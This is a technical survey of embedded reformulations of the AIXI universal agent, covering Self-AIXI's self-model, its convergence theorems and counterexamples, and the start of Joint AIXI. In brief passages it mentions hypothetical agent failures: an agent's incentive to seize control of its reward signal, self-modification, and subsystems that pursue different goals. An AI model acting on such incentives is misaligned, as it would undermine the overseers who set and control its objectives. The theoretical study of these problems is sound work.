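# Embedded versions of AIXI, 2023–2026: universal agents that model themselves as part of the world

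## AIXI and the problems of an agent inside its world

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter introduced it, under the name AIξ, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It combines two older theories. Decision theory picks the best action for an agent that already knows the probabilities of the outcomes. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies probabilities to a learner that knows nothing in advance. Hutter argued that the combination is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but that its major drawback is that no computer can compute what it does.

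AIXI is a dualistic agent, meaning that it is outside its world and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. A physical robot or a running program is inside the world, so accidents can damage it, engineers can rewrite it, and other machines can copy or predict it. An embedded agent is part of the world it has beliefs about, and since 2023 several researchers have tried to rebuild AIXI as one.

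### Histories, policies, environments and value

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives a percept $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which is an observation $o_t$ together with a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, while the reward could come from a person who presses a button. The history is the full record so far:

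$$h_{<t} = a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ for each next action. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$ for each next percept, given the history and the latest action. Both may depend on everything that has happened. As Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out, this setting drops most of the usual simplifying assumptions of reinforcement learning, and an environment may even contain traps from which the agent never escapes. Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every history:

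$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\, \nu(e_k \mid h_{<k} a_k)$$

Each step contributes one factor from the agent and one from the world.

The value of a policy is the reward that the agent can expect from following it. A sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite, so later rewards count for less: a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use this form, with rewards between 0 and 1:

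$$V_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_{\nu}^{\pi}\Big( \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t} \Big)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only rescales the sum so that values also lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and the first 459 steps account for 99% of the total weight.

### The mixture, the Solomonoff prior and AIXI's choice rule

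An agent that does not know its environment needs hypotheses about it. Take a countable class of environments and give each one a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, with the weights adding up to one. The mixture $\xi$ predicts the next percept by a weighted average, and Bayes' rule then adjusts the weights:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$$

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)}$$

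A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the actual percept a higher probability than the mixture did. Suppose an agent pulls a lever and considers two environments equally likely, one that gives a reward with probability 0.9 and one that gives it with probability 0.3. Under the mixture, a reward has probability 0.6. If the reward comes, the weight of the first environment rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and a second reward raises it to 0.9.

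Both formulas express the dualistic boundary mathematically by taking the action as given. Only percepts change the weights, so the agent learns nothing about the world from the fact that it took a particular action.

AIXI owes its generality to its choice of class and weights, which come from Solomonoff. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can emulate every other computer once it receives the right opening stretch of code, and feed it coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$:

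$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A 20-bit program contributes about one millionth, and a 30-bit program contributes 1/1,024 as much. Simple explanations therefore get the most weight, but every explanation that fits the data keeps some. The choice of $U$ matters only up to a constant factor, as *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) explains, although that factor can be large.

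The same prior can also be written as a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approximate the probabilities from below. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may be less than one, because a program may stop producing output. Each member $\nu$ gets a weight of about $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. AIXI uses the same kind of weighted mixture over environments, which are programs that read actions and write percepts.

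It then plans. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line, for a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and without discounting. The line is easier to read in two parts. The first part adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that would answer the actions $a_{1:m}$, from the first step to the last, with exactly the percepts $e_{1:m}$:

$$W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\, =\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-|q|}$$

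Programs that contradict the percepts already received drop out, which is all that learning amounts to here. The second part picks the action, with $R_k$ for the total reward from the present step $k$ to the end of the lifetime:

$$a_k \in \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} R_k\, W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})$$

AIXI evaluates the alternating sums and maxima backwards in time. It averages over the possible last percepts, picks the best action before them, and repeats this for each earlier step until it reaches the present action.

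In the earlier notation, AIXI is a policy that maximises $V_{\xi}^{\pi}$ for the universal mixture $\xi$. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that several policies can tie for the maximum. Strictly, then, the name covers a family of agents.

### Why the mixture comes to predict the truth

Suppose that the true environment $\mu$ belongs to the class. The mixture then gives every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability:

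$$\xi^{\pi}(h) \ge w(\mu)\, \mu^{\pi}(h) \quad \text{for every history } h$$

Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. A deterministic world shows why it is enough for learning. Let $Y$ be the probability that the mixture gave to the data so far, divided by the true probability, which here is one. Whenever the symbol with the highest probability under the mixture turns out wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most one half, so $Y$ at least halves. $Y$ starts at one and never falls below $w(\mu)$, the prior weight of the true world. If that weight is $2^{-20}$, the mixture can make at most 20 wrong predictions, even over an infinite future.

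In a random world even a forecaster who knows the truth keeps making mistakes, so counting them no longer works. The ratio still does. If the data come from the true distribution, the expected next value of $Y$ equals its present value, and a nonnegative quantity with this property settles at a limit with probability one. The grain of truth keeps the limit above zero. Successive values of $Y$ then differ by a factor ever closer to one, so the mixture and the truth end up giving nearly the same probability to what happens next. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962. With probability one, the two distributions come to agree about all events at once, including events that concern the endless future:

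$$D_{\infty}(\xi^{\pi}, \mu^{\pi} \mid h_{<t}) \to 0$$

$D_{\infty}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The theorem does not require the world to repeat itself or to be stationary, so it can cover a world with many other learners.

However, convergence holds only for the policy the agent follows. Leike stresses that an agent generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes, because it gets no evidence about them. It may therefore predict the results of its own actions perfectly and still be wrong about what other actions would lead to.

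The condition about the class is also hard to drop, because a hypothesis with a prior weight of zero keeps that weight whatever the agent sees. The theorem still holds under absolute continuity, a condition slightly weaker than a grain of truth, which requires that any event to which the mixture assigns probability zero also has true probability zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for the two distributions to merge. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) adds that the condition is natural for a Bayesian considering what to believe about future forecasts, but much more restrictive when applied to two arbitrary forecasters. No class is large enough to avoid the problem. For any predictor, one can define a deterministic binary sequence in which the predictor always assigns the next symbol a probability of at most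 one half, so its predictions are wrong at least half the time in expectation.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) is an informal survey of obstacles to a theory of agents inside their environments. It points out that even when a mixture's class does not contain the truth, the mixture's total prediction loss exceeds that of any hypothesis $\nu$ in the class by at most $\log(1/w(\nu))$. On this view, AIXI need not assume that the world is computable, because the bound only compares it with computable predictors. But if the truth is outside the class, the weights may oscillate forever and the probabilities may be badly calibrated. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, also all assume that the truth is in the class.

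### Seven problems

For an algorithm that plays chess or Go, the dualistic picture is accurate. It breaks down once the world contains the agent, or something of the same kind. AIXI's class holds the lower semicomputable environments, and AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. Critics drew several distinct complaints from facts like this one:

1. AIXI's own policy lies outside its hypotheses. The mixture covers environments only, and no lower semicomputable hypothesis would reproduce AIXI's behaviour even if the class covered actions as well.
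2. Other agents like it lie outside too. When two AIXIs meet, each one's true environment contains the other, so neither has a grain of truth and the guarantee of convergence lapses for both.
3. It is unclear what an agent should infer from its own action, or from one it will not take. An action may carry news about copies of the agent, and an agent that can foresee its choice has no obvious way to assess the alternatives.
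4. AIXI cannot represent being damaged or destroyed. Its hypotheses describe where percepts come from, and none of them describes the machine that turns percepts into actions.
5. It cannot represent changes to its own program or goals. The choice rule assumes that AIXI will maximise the same rewards by the same procedure at every later step, whatever happens in the environment.
6. It has unlimited computation. AIXI weighs every program and plans through its whole lifetime, while an agent inside a world is smaller than that world and cannot hold even one complete model of it.
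7. Parts of an agent may pursue aims of their own. AIXI is a formula and has no working parts, but a system that someone builds has many.

Hutter had already raised several of these questions. His 2012 overview imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society. He expected it to improve itself because doing so would bring reward, and thought that whether it would kill itself depended on whether its upbringing led it to expect heaven or hell. He left open how it would behave towards another AIXI and whether it had a model of itself. He saw AIXI's formal definition as an advantage because it lets people turn such questions into mathematical ones.

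### How the critics argued

*The Problem with AIXI* is an essay in dialogue form, published on the forum LessWrong before the survey by Demski and Garrabrant. "Rob" speaks for the author and for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and an invented "Xia" defends AIXI. The essay concentrates on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and traces them to one cause. A Solomonoff learner looks for the simplest program that would emit its sensory data, but does not try to identify which physical process in the world is doing the sensing and computing. Rob argues that if two physically identical AIXI-type machines met, neither could draw a direct conclusion about its own computations from the other's. People draw that kind of conclusion immediately when they see someone else suffer brain damage.

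Xia's best reply appeals to universality. Any better-designed agent would presumably be computable, so AIXI's class already includes its predictions, and AIXI will come to rely on them if they prove more accurate. Rob answers that AIXI can only give a hypothesis more weight for its success in predicting past percepts. For every program that correctly predicts a radical break, such as the effect of new hardware, there will be simpler programs that match it on all past data and then predict that experience will go on as before. AIXI has no reason to prefer the right program until the break has happened, which is sometimes too late. Rob's answer is plausible, but it depends on a claim about the relative length of programs that the essay supports with examples and does not prove. Rob's alternative is to give an agent revisable "bridge hypotheses", beliefs about how its experiences correspond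 to physical events. Xia objects that nobody has shown mathematically that this works better, and Rob concedes that the worry is reasonable.

Demski and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, first released a broader survey in 2018 and substantially revised it in August 2020. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. They use AIXI as their model of Alexei. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of parts like those around her. The survey derives four headings from these features: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the headings overlap.

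Problem 3 belongs to decision theory. The central example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the five if it finds a proof that the five brings more, and otherwise takes the ten. If it proved the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0", it would take the five. The second half of the sentence would then be true because the agent does not take the ten, and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that whenever a system can prove "a proof of P would make P true", it can prove P. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof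 and takes the five without making a logical mistake.

Using probabilities does not solve the problem. If an agent is certain it will not take the ten, it gives that action a probability of zero, and the expected reward from taking it becomes zero divided by zero. Forcing the agent to act at random now and then keeps every action's probability above zero and lets the agent gain experience of each one. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a flaw in this approach with a job interview for a security guard, where the interviewer can read the candidate's source code. A rare, random theft might benefit the candidate because the interviewer could not foresee it, but the interviewer would reject a candidate with a standing disposition to steal. Random actions can therefore mislead the agent about the results of taking the same actions as a policy.

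Problems 1, 2 and 6 fall under embedded world-models. Problem 2 is harder to repair than it looks. When two players each have a class of policies that the other might be following, the first player's best policy against her mixture of those policies may be missing from the second player's class. Adding it changes the second player's mixture and therefore his best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's class. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop and conclude that the class must be a fixed point, meaning that it already contains the best policies of agents who reason with it. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle, had provided one such class by 2016. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this solution but object that its agents still have unlimited computing power.

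The two critiques disagree about problem 6. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that the flaw in Solomonoff induction is its Cartesian outlook, which would remain even if someone could compute it. Demski and Garrabrant agree that a useful theory need not run on a computer, but they consider an agent being smaller than its world a problem in principle. A theory that explains rationality only for agents far larger than their worlds leaves out what an agent should believe when it cannot work out the consequences of its own beliefs. Their position seems stronger, since an agent that foresees every consequence of its beliefs never faces that question.

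Problem 4 also fits best under embedded world-models, specifically naturalized induction, the survey's term for learning world-models that include the learner. Problem 5 belongs partly there but mostly under robust delegation, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor, or its own future self, that is more capable than it is. If the agent trusts its successor because it trusts the output of its own reasoning, Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. An agent that trusts without any reason can put off a task forever, each day confident that a later self will do it. Robust delegation also covers an agent's incentive to seize control of its reward signal.

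Problem 7 is subsystem alignment. A system may split a task among components that then work against each other, or it may search through so many candidate solutions that it finds one that is itself an optimiser with a somewhat different goal. The LessWrong essay has no counterpart to this problem, and the formula for AIXI offers no starting point for analysing it.

Neither critique proves a theorem about AIXI's failures, and for years hardly anyone tried the most direct repair. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, remark that researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that AIXI would fail if one simply let the Solomonoff prior predict its actions along with its percepts. The main works that take up such repairs, or bear on them, appeared in this order:

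- December 2023: Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues, *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, on Self-AIXI, which plans one step ahead and leaves the rest to a learned prediction of its own actions.
- 2024: Hutter, Quarel and Catt, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook on the theory that also treats safety.
- April 2025: Wyeth and Hutter, on Joint AIXI, which plans with one Solomonoff mixture over actions and percepts together.
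- 2025: Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, *Limit-computable grains of truth for arbitrary computable extensive-form (un)known games*, on hypothesis classes that contain the agents who use them.
- 2025: Wyeth and Hutter, *Value under ignorance in universal artificial intelligence*, on the value of histories that may break off.
- November 2025: Meulemans and colleagues, on agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, each with the agent inside it.

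## Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI replans its whole future at every step. Practical systems save much of this work by learning. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for a good move and train a network to predict the moves that the search finds. The network's predictions then guide later searches. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, asked whether a universal agent could rely almost entirely on this kind of learning and still do as well as AIXI. Their agent, Self-AIXI, plans one step ahead and uses a self-model, a learned prediction of its own actions, for everything after that.

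The first of the seven problems is that AIXI has no hypotheses about its own policy. Self-AIXI has such hypotheses but keeps them separate from its hypotheses about the world, so it is still a dualistic agent.

### Two mixtures and one step of planning

Self-AIXI learns about its environment exactly as AIXI does, with the mixture $\xi$ and the weights $w(\nu)$. It adds a second mixture $\zeta$, over a class of policies with prior weights $\omega(\pi)$:

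$$\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\, \pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

$$\omega(\pi \mid h_{1:t}) = \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})\, \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t \mid h_{<t})}$$

The mixture $\zeta$ is the self-model. The agent treats its own past actions as data from an unknown policy. It updates the weights of environments only on percepts and the weights of policies only on actions.

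To compare actions, the agent uses Q-values. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value $Q_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ from then on, in environment $\nu$. Self-AIXI averages it over both mixtures and takes the action with the highest average:

$$Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h_{<t}, a) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h_{<t} a) \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, Q_{\nu}^{\pi}(h_{<t}, a)$$

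$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h_{<t}, a)$$

AIXI's choice rule maximizes over actions at every future step, because AIXI assumes that it will always make the best choice. Self-AIXI maximizes only over its present action and expects to act afterward as its self-model predicts. Catt and colleagues note that the values of actions under this rule are typically easier to estimate in practice, since they concern the policy the agent is already following.

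### A self-model that is wrong about a road not taken

A small game shows what can go wrong. The game repeats in episodes of at most two moves. On the first move, L gives a reward of 0.4 and ends the episode, while R leads to a second move. On the second move, R gives a reward of 1 and L gives 0. For simplicity, the example ignores discounting and treats each episode separately.

Suppose the self-model gives a second R a probability of 0.3. Then L is worth 0.4 and R is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so Self-AIXI takes L. AIXI assumes that it will choose well on the second move, so it values R at 1 and takes R. Self-AIXI would also choose R on the second move, where it compares 1 with 0, but it never reaches that move, so it never produces the action that would correct its self-model.

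More data may not help, even if the policy class contains the agent's actual policy. Here, Self-AIXI plays L on every first move and R on any second move. If this policy has some prior weight, that weight rises towards one as the Ls accumulate, and the self-model comes to predict everything the agent does. But the value of opening with R depends on what the self-model predicts after an opening R, and that move would rule out the actual policy, which never opens with R. The remaining policies are those that open with L in every earlier episode and with R in the present one. If, among these, the ones that continue with L always outweigh the ones that continue with R by seven to three, the predicted probability of a second R stays at 0.3 forever.

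The example also shows the effect of a slip in the original definition. The formula printed by Catt and colleagues weights the policies by $\omega(\pi \mid h_{<t})$, without updating on the action under evaluation. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that this conflicts with the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper and is probably unintended. With the update, the agent treats its own action as evidence about which policy it is running, which can change its choice. If the actual policy has a weight of 0.9, R is worth 0.3 with the update. Without it, R is worth at least 0.9, because the actual policy would play R on the second move.

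### Why one-step improvements can add up to full planning

In many games, experience does correct the self-model. If L gave a reward of only 0.2 in the game above, Self-AIXI would choose R, whose estimated value is 0.3, then play R again at the second move and receive 1. As the self-model is updated on this second R, the move's predicted probability rises, and the estimated value of the first R rises towards 1.

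The general mechanism starts from a simple inequality. The highest Q-value is never below the average Q-value, so

$$\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a) \ge \sum_a \zeta(a \mid h)\, Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a) = V_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h)$$

The agent therefore estimates that its action is at least as good as the behaviour its self-model predicted. Once the self-model has learned to predict these better actions, its predictions include one step of planning at every later time, and maximising over the current action adds another. When the self-model has learned to predict the resulting actions too, the agent is in effect planning two steps ahead, then three, and so on.

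Suppose an agent in a corridor makes three moves, where only R, R, R earns a reward of 1 and any L ends the episode with nothing. If the self-model gives R a probability of one half on each later move, the first R is worth 0.25. Once the self-model has learned that the agent always plays R on the last move, that value rises to 0.5. Once it has learned the same about the middle move, the value rises to 1, which full planning would have given from the start.

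To turn this into a proof, let $\Delta(h) = V_{\xi}^{*}(h) - V_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h)$ be the gap between the best achievable value and the value of following the self-model. Part of the gap is what a single step of maximisation would gain right now. Call an upper bound on the average of this part $\beta$. The rest is a gap that remains at the next step, reduced by the discount factor:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(h) \le \beta + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\, \Delta(hae)\Big]$$

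The maximum on the right runs over all actions, including those the agent does not take. The self-model may be excellent wherever the agent goes and poor everywhere else, and then the right-hand side stays large. Catt and colleagues rule this out by assumption. They call a policy "sensible off-policy" if, from some time on,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid ha)\, \Delta(hae)\Big] \le (1+\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\,\Delta(hae), \qquad 1+\alpha < 1/\gamma$$

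where the right-hand side averages over the actions that the agent actually takes. Deviating from its usual behaviour may therefore lead the agent to places where the self-model is worse, but only slightly worse on average.

Now let $\delta$ be the largest expected gap from that time on. The two inequalities give $\delta \le \beta + \gamma(1+\alpha)\delta$, and hence

$$\delta \le \frac{\beta}{1 - \gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

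With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the gap is at most about 0.018, and it goes to zero as $\beta$ goes to zero.

The two-move game violates the condition for every $\alpha$. After L the episode is over, so the gap is 0. After R the best achievable value is 1 and the self-model's value is 0.3, so the gap is 0.7. Since the agent always takes L, the condition requires 0.7 to be at most $(1+\alpha)$ times 0, which is 0.

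The condition is also stricter for patient agents. $\alpha$ can be as high as 0.11 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but must stay below about 0.0101 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In the second case, the expected gap after the worst action can exceed the gap after the agent's own actions by only about 1%.

### The convergence theorems

The main theorem needs two assumptions: Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to its policy class, and it is sensible off-policy. The first assumption gives the self-model a grain of truth. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, with policies and environments exchanging roles, then shows that the self-model's predictions converge to the agent's real behaviour along the histories that the agent produces. There is less and less for a single step of maximisation to gain, so $\beta$ goes to zero, and Catt and colleagues conclude that

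$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}^{\pi_S}\big[ V_{\xi}^{*}(h_{<t}) - V_{\xi}^{\pi_S}(h_{<t}) \big] \to 0$$

One line of their proof equates the value of Self-AIXI with its highest Q-value, but the two are not equal in general. In the version of the game where L gives a reward of 0.2, the highest Q-value at the start is 0.3, but Self-AIXI goes on to receive 1. The proof still holds because it needs only two weaker facts: Self-AIXI does at least as well as its self-model, and the gain from one maximising step is no larger than the distance between the self-model's predictions and the agent's behaviour.

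The expectation in this theorem is over the environments in the mixture. A second theorem gives the same result in expectation under the true environment $\mu$, for every $\mu$ in the class. Because of the grain of truth, the expected gap under $\mu$ is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times the gap under the mixture. That factor may be very large, but it is fixed, so the gap still goes to zero. The result can also be stated in terms of Legg–Hutter intelligence, the weighted average of a policy's value over all environments in the class. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, and Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from that score goes to zero.

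These statements concern value according to the agent's beliefs. To show that Self-AIXI also comes to earn as much reward as AIXI in the true environment, Catt and colleagues further assume that the mixture learns to predict what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI at any point. This assumption is demanding because it concerns actions that Self-AIXI may never take.

The last theorem concerns self-optimisation. In some classes of environments, a single sequence of policies can approach optimal behaviour whichever environment is the true one. In those classes, AIXI also approaches optimal behaviour. Self-AIXI does too if its self-model's value never falls short of the value of those policies by more than a vanishing amount. Catt and colleagues had not found an interesting pair of classes that meets all these conditions. They also caution that, with the geometric discounting used here,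 there may be no widely recognised class of environments in which any policy is self-optimising.

The assumption that the agent's policy belongs to its own class is circular, because adding Self-AIXI's policy to the class may change that policy. The same kind of loop makes problem 2 hard to repair. A mixture $\xi$ can be added to its own class without this problem, since averaging $\xi$ with itself gives $\xi$ again. Using the class of all computable policies does not help, because Self-AIXI with that class is not computable. Catt and colleagues left open whether suitable classes exist, and Wyeth and colleagues constructed some using reflective oracles. Wyeth and colleagues did not address the off-policy condition, which they considered technical and slightly unnatural, and they remarked that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

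### Experiments with an approximation

Catt and colleagues also ran a small test based on MC-AIXI-CTW, an older approximation of AIXI that can run on an ordinary computer. It learns its environment with context tree weighting, an efficient way to average over many predictors that each use a limited stretch of recent history. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates promising sequences of actions. When a simulation goes past the explored part of the tree, the original program picks the remaining actions uniformly at random, while the self-predicting version draws them from a second context-tree model trained on the agent's own actions.

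Both agents played five small games for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations before each action. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

| Environment | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased Rock Paper Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-predicting agent did clearly better than the original program in the first three games. Catt and colleagues report no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. The original program can also reach optimal performance in the first three, given more data and computation, so the self-predicting agent's advantage is speed.

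This is modest evidence. Each score comes from a single run. The self-predicting agent still searched a tree, so the test shows that a self-model can make search more efficient but provides little evidence about whether it can replace search. Both agents also took about 200 random actions per run, because the probability of a random action began at 0.2 and shrank by 0.1% per step. Random actions can take an agent to places that its own policy avoids, and the agent in the two-move game fails because it takes none.

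Catt and colleagues see more promise in strong sequence predictors such as large language models, which could serve as both mixtures. They add that their guarantees do not apply if the self-model is a black box that does not follow Bayes' rule.

### A Solomonoff prior that breaks the condition

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except in some exotic classes. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for Solomonoff priors, and for a wider family of agents. The two-move game would be easy for an agent that planned two steps ahead, so they considered agents that plan any fixed number $k$ of steps before they fall back on the self-model:

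$$Q^{k}(h, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi(e \mid ha)}\Big[ (1-\gamma)\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{k-1}(hae, a') \Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward in percept $e$, and $Q^1$ is Self-AIXI's Q-value. The counterexample shows that such an agent may never begin to accumulate planning steps. This contradicts the intuition that every such agent should end up planning like AIXI, since a self-model that has learned $k$-step planning turns the next $k$ steps into $2k$.

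Its environment has two actions, "up" and "down". Each up gives a fixed reward $c$ until the agent first plays down, after which up always gives 0. A down gives 1 if the previous $k$ actions were also down, and 0 otherwise. So an agent that switches to down and keeps playing it gets no reward for $k$ steps, then 1 at every step after that.

With $k = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 0.85$, playing up forever is worth 0.85, while playing down forever is worth 0.9 because only the first reward is missing. But if the self-model predicts up after every history, a one-step planner expects a down to bring 0 now and 0 forever after, so it plays up. A larger $k$ does not help, because the environment depends on $k$ too. Any plan that begins with a down pays nothing for all $k$ planned steps, and the agent starts relying on the self-model just before the rewards would start. As in the two-move game, the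 self-model is wrong about the agent. If the one-step planner had played down once, another down would pay immediately, and it would keep playing down.

The hard part of the proof is obtaining such a self-model from a Solomonoff prior. Giving the policy "always up" a high weight is not enough, because a single down refutes it. After $k$ downs, the self-model consists entirely of other programs, many of which would keep playing down. Meulemans and colleagues therefore design the universal machine, which determines the length of every program.

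Their machine gives its shortest codes, of 1 to $\ell$ bits, to $\ell$ programs that always play up when used as policies and reproduce the true environment when used as environments. Together these programs have a weight of at least $1 - 2^{-\ell}$, or 1,023/1,024 for $\ell = 10$. This weight determines what the agent believes at the start and for as long as it plays up.

For histories that contain downs, the proof pairs every other program with a "reverting" twin, which behaves like the original until the history contains $k$ downs in a row and then plays up forever. The twin's code on this machine is at least $\ell - 1$ bits shorter than the original's, so for $\ell = 10$ the twin has at least 512 times the weight. After the agent has played up for a while and then down $k$ times, any program that is consistent with this history and would continue with down has a twin that predicted the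 history equally well and has far more weight. The self-model therefore assigns a high probability to the agent returning to up, and the designer can make that probability as close to one as desired.

The agent's beliefs about the environment are nearly correct throughout, so AIXI with the same machine plays "down" from the first step. But the $k$-step planner plays "up" forever, and each "up" confirms its self-model. This happens even when the agent's own policy is in its policy class. Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction to their own agents, which use one mixture over whole universes instead of two separate mixtures. Cole Wyeth pointed to the failure of Self-AIXI at about the same time, but without a rigorous proof.

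The construction adapts an earlier result by Leike and Hutter about AIXI. With a badly chosen machine, AIXI can believe that any departure from its current policy leads to disaster, so it never tests that belief. Self-AIXI has the same weakness and can also be trapped by a false belief about what it would do next.

The counterexample settles the conjecture for Solomonoff priors as a family, because the theory has no agreed way to exclude contrived machines. It does not show that the condition fails for a machine that nobody designed to break it. The loss is also small in the cases that the proof covers. The reward $c$ has to lie between $\gamma^{k+1}$ and $\gamma^k$, so an agent that plays up loses less than $\gamma^k(1-\gamma)$ in value. That is 0.05 in the example above, and less than 0.01 for a one-step planner with $\gamma = 0.99$. The loss can be much larger with a less carefully chosen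 policy class. In the two-move game, the agent earns 0.4 when it could have earned 1.

### A planning horizon that grows

Meulemans and colleagues avoid the off-policy condition by letting the agent plan further ahead as time goes on. They prove that if the horizon $k_t$ grows without limit and errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero, its policy comes arbitrarily close to the best response to its beliefs. The mixture still needs a grain of truth, and it must give every history a positive probability.

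Discounting limits the harm a bad self-model can do. An agent that plans $k$ steps ahead uses its self-model only for later rewards, whose total weight is $\gamma^k$. Even a completely mistaken self-model can therefore distort the value of an action by at most $\gamma^k$. These errors can recur at every later step, but their discounted sum is at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, which goes to zero as the planning horizon grows. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a horizon of 917 steps keeps the total loss below 0.01 whatever the self-model predicts.

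The horizon can grow arbitrarily slowly, which delays the computation that long plans require but does not avoid it. Each extra step multiplies the number of possible futures by the number of actions times the number of percepts. With two of each, a ten-step plan covers about a million sequences, and the number of sequences for a 917-step plan has 553 digits. Self-AIXI was meant to replace this kind of search with learning. The repair restores the guarantee by reintroducing the search, and the self-model's influence on the agent's choices fades as the horizon lengthens.

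## Joint AIXI, one predictor for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps one mixture for its actions and another for its percepts, and neither learns from the other's data. A more direct way to embed AIXI is to use a single mixture for both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent Joint AIXI. Its actions and percepts form one long sequence, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \dots$, and a Solomonoff learner can try to predict any sequence. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) recalls having once thought that this change solved the embedding problem, but now considers Joint AIXI a worse theory of intelligence than AIXI.

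### How an action changes the weights

Joint AIXI's hypotheses are universes. A universe $\lambda$ is a distribution over whole histories, so it generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The mixture of all lower semicomputable universes is the Solomonoff prior $M$, applied to the interleaved sequence:

$$M(h) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda)\, \lambda(h)$$

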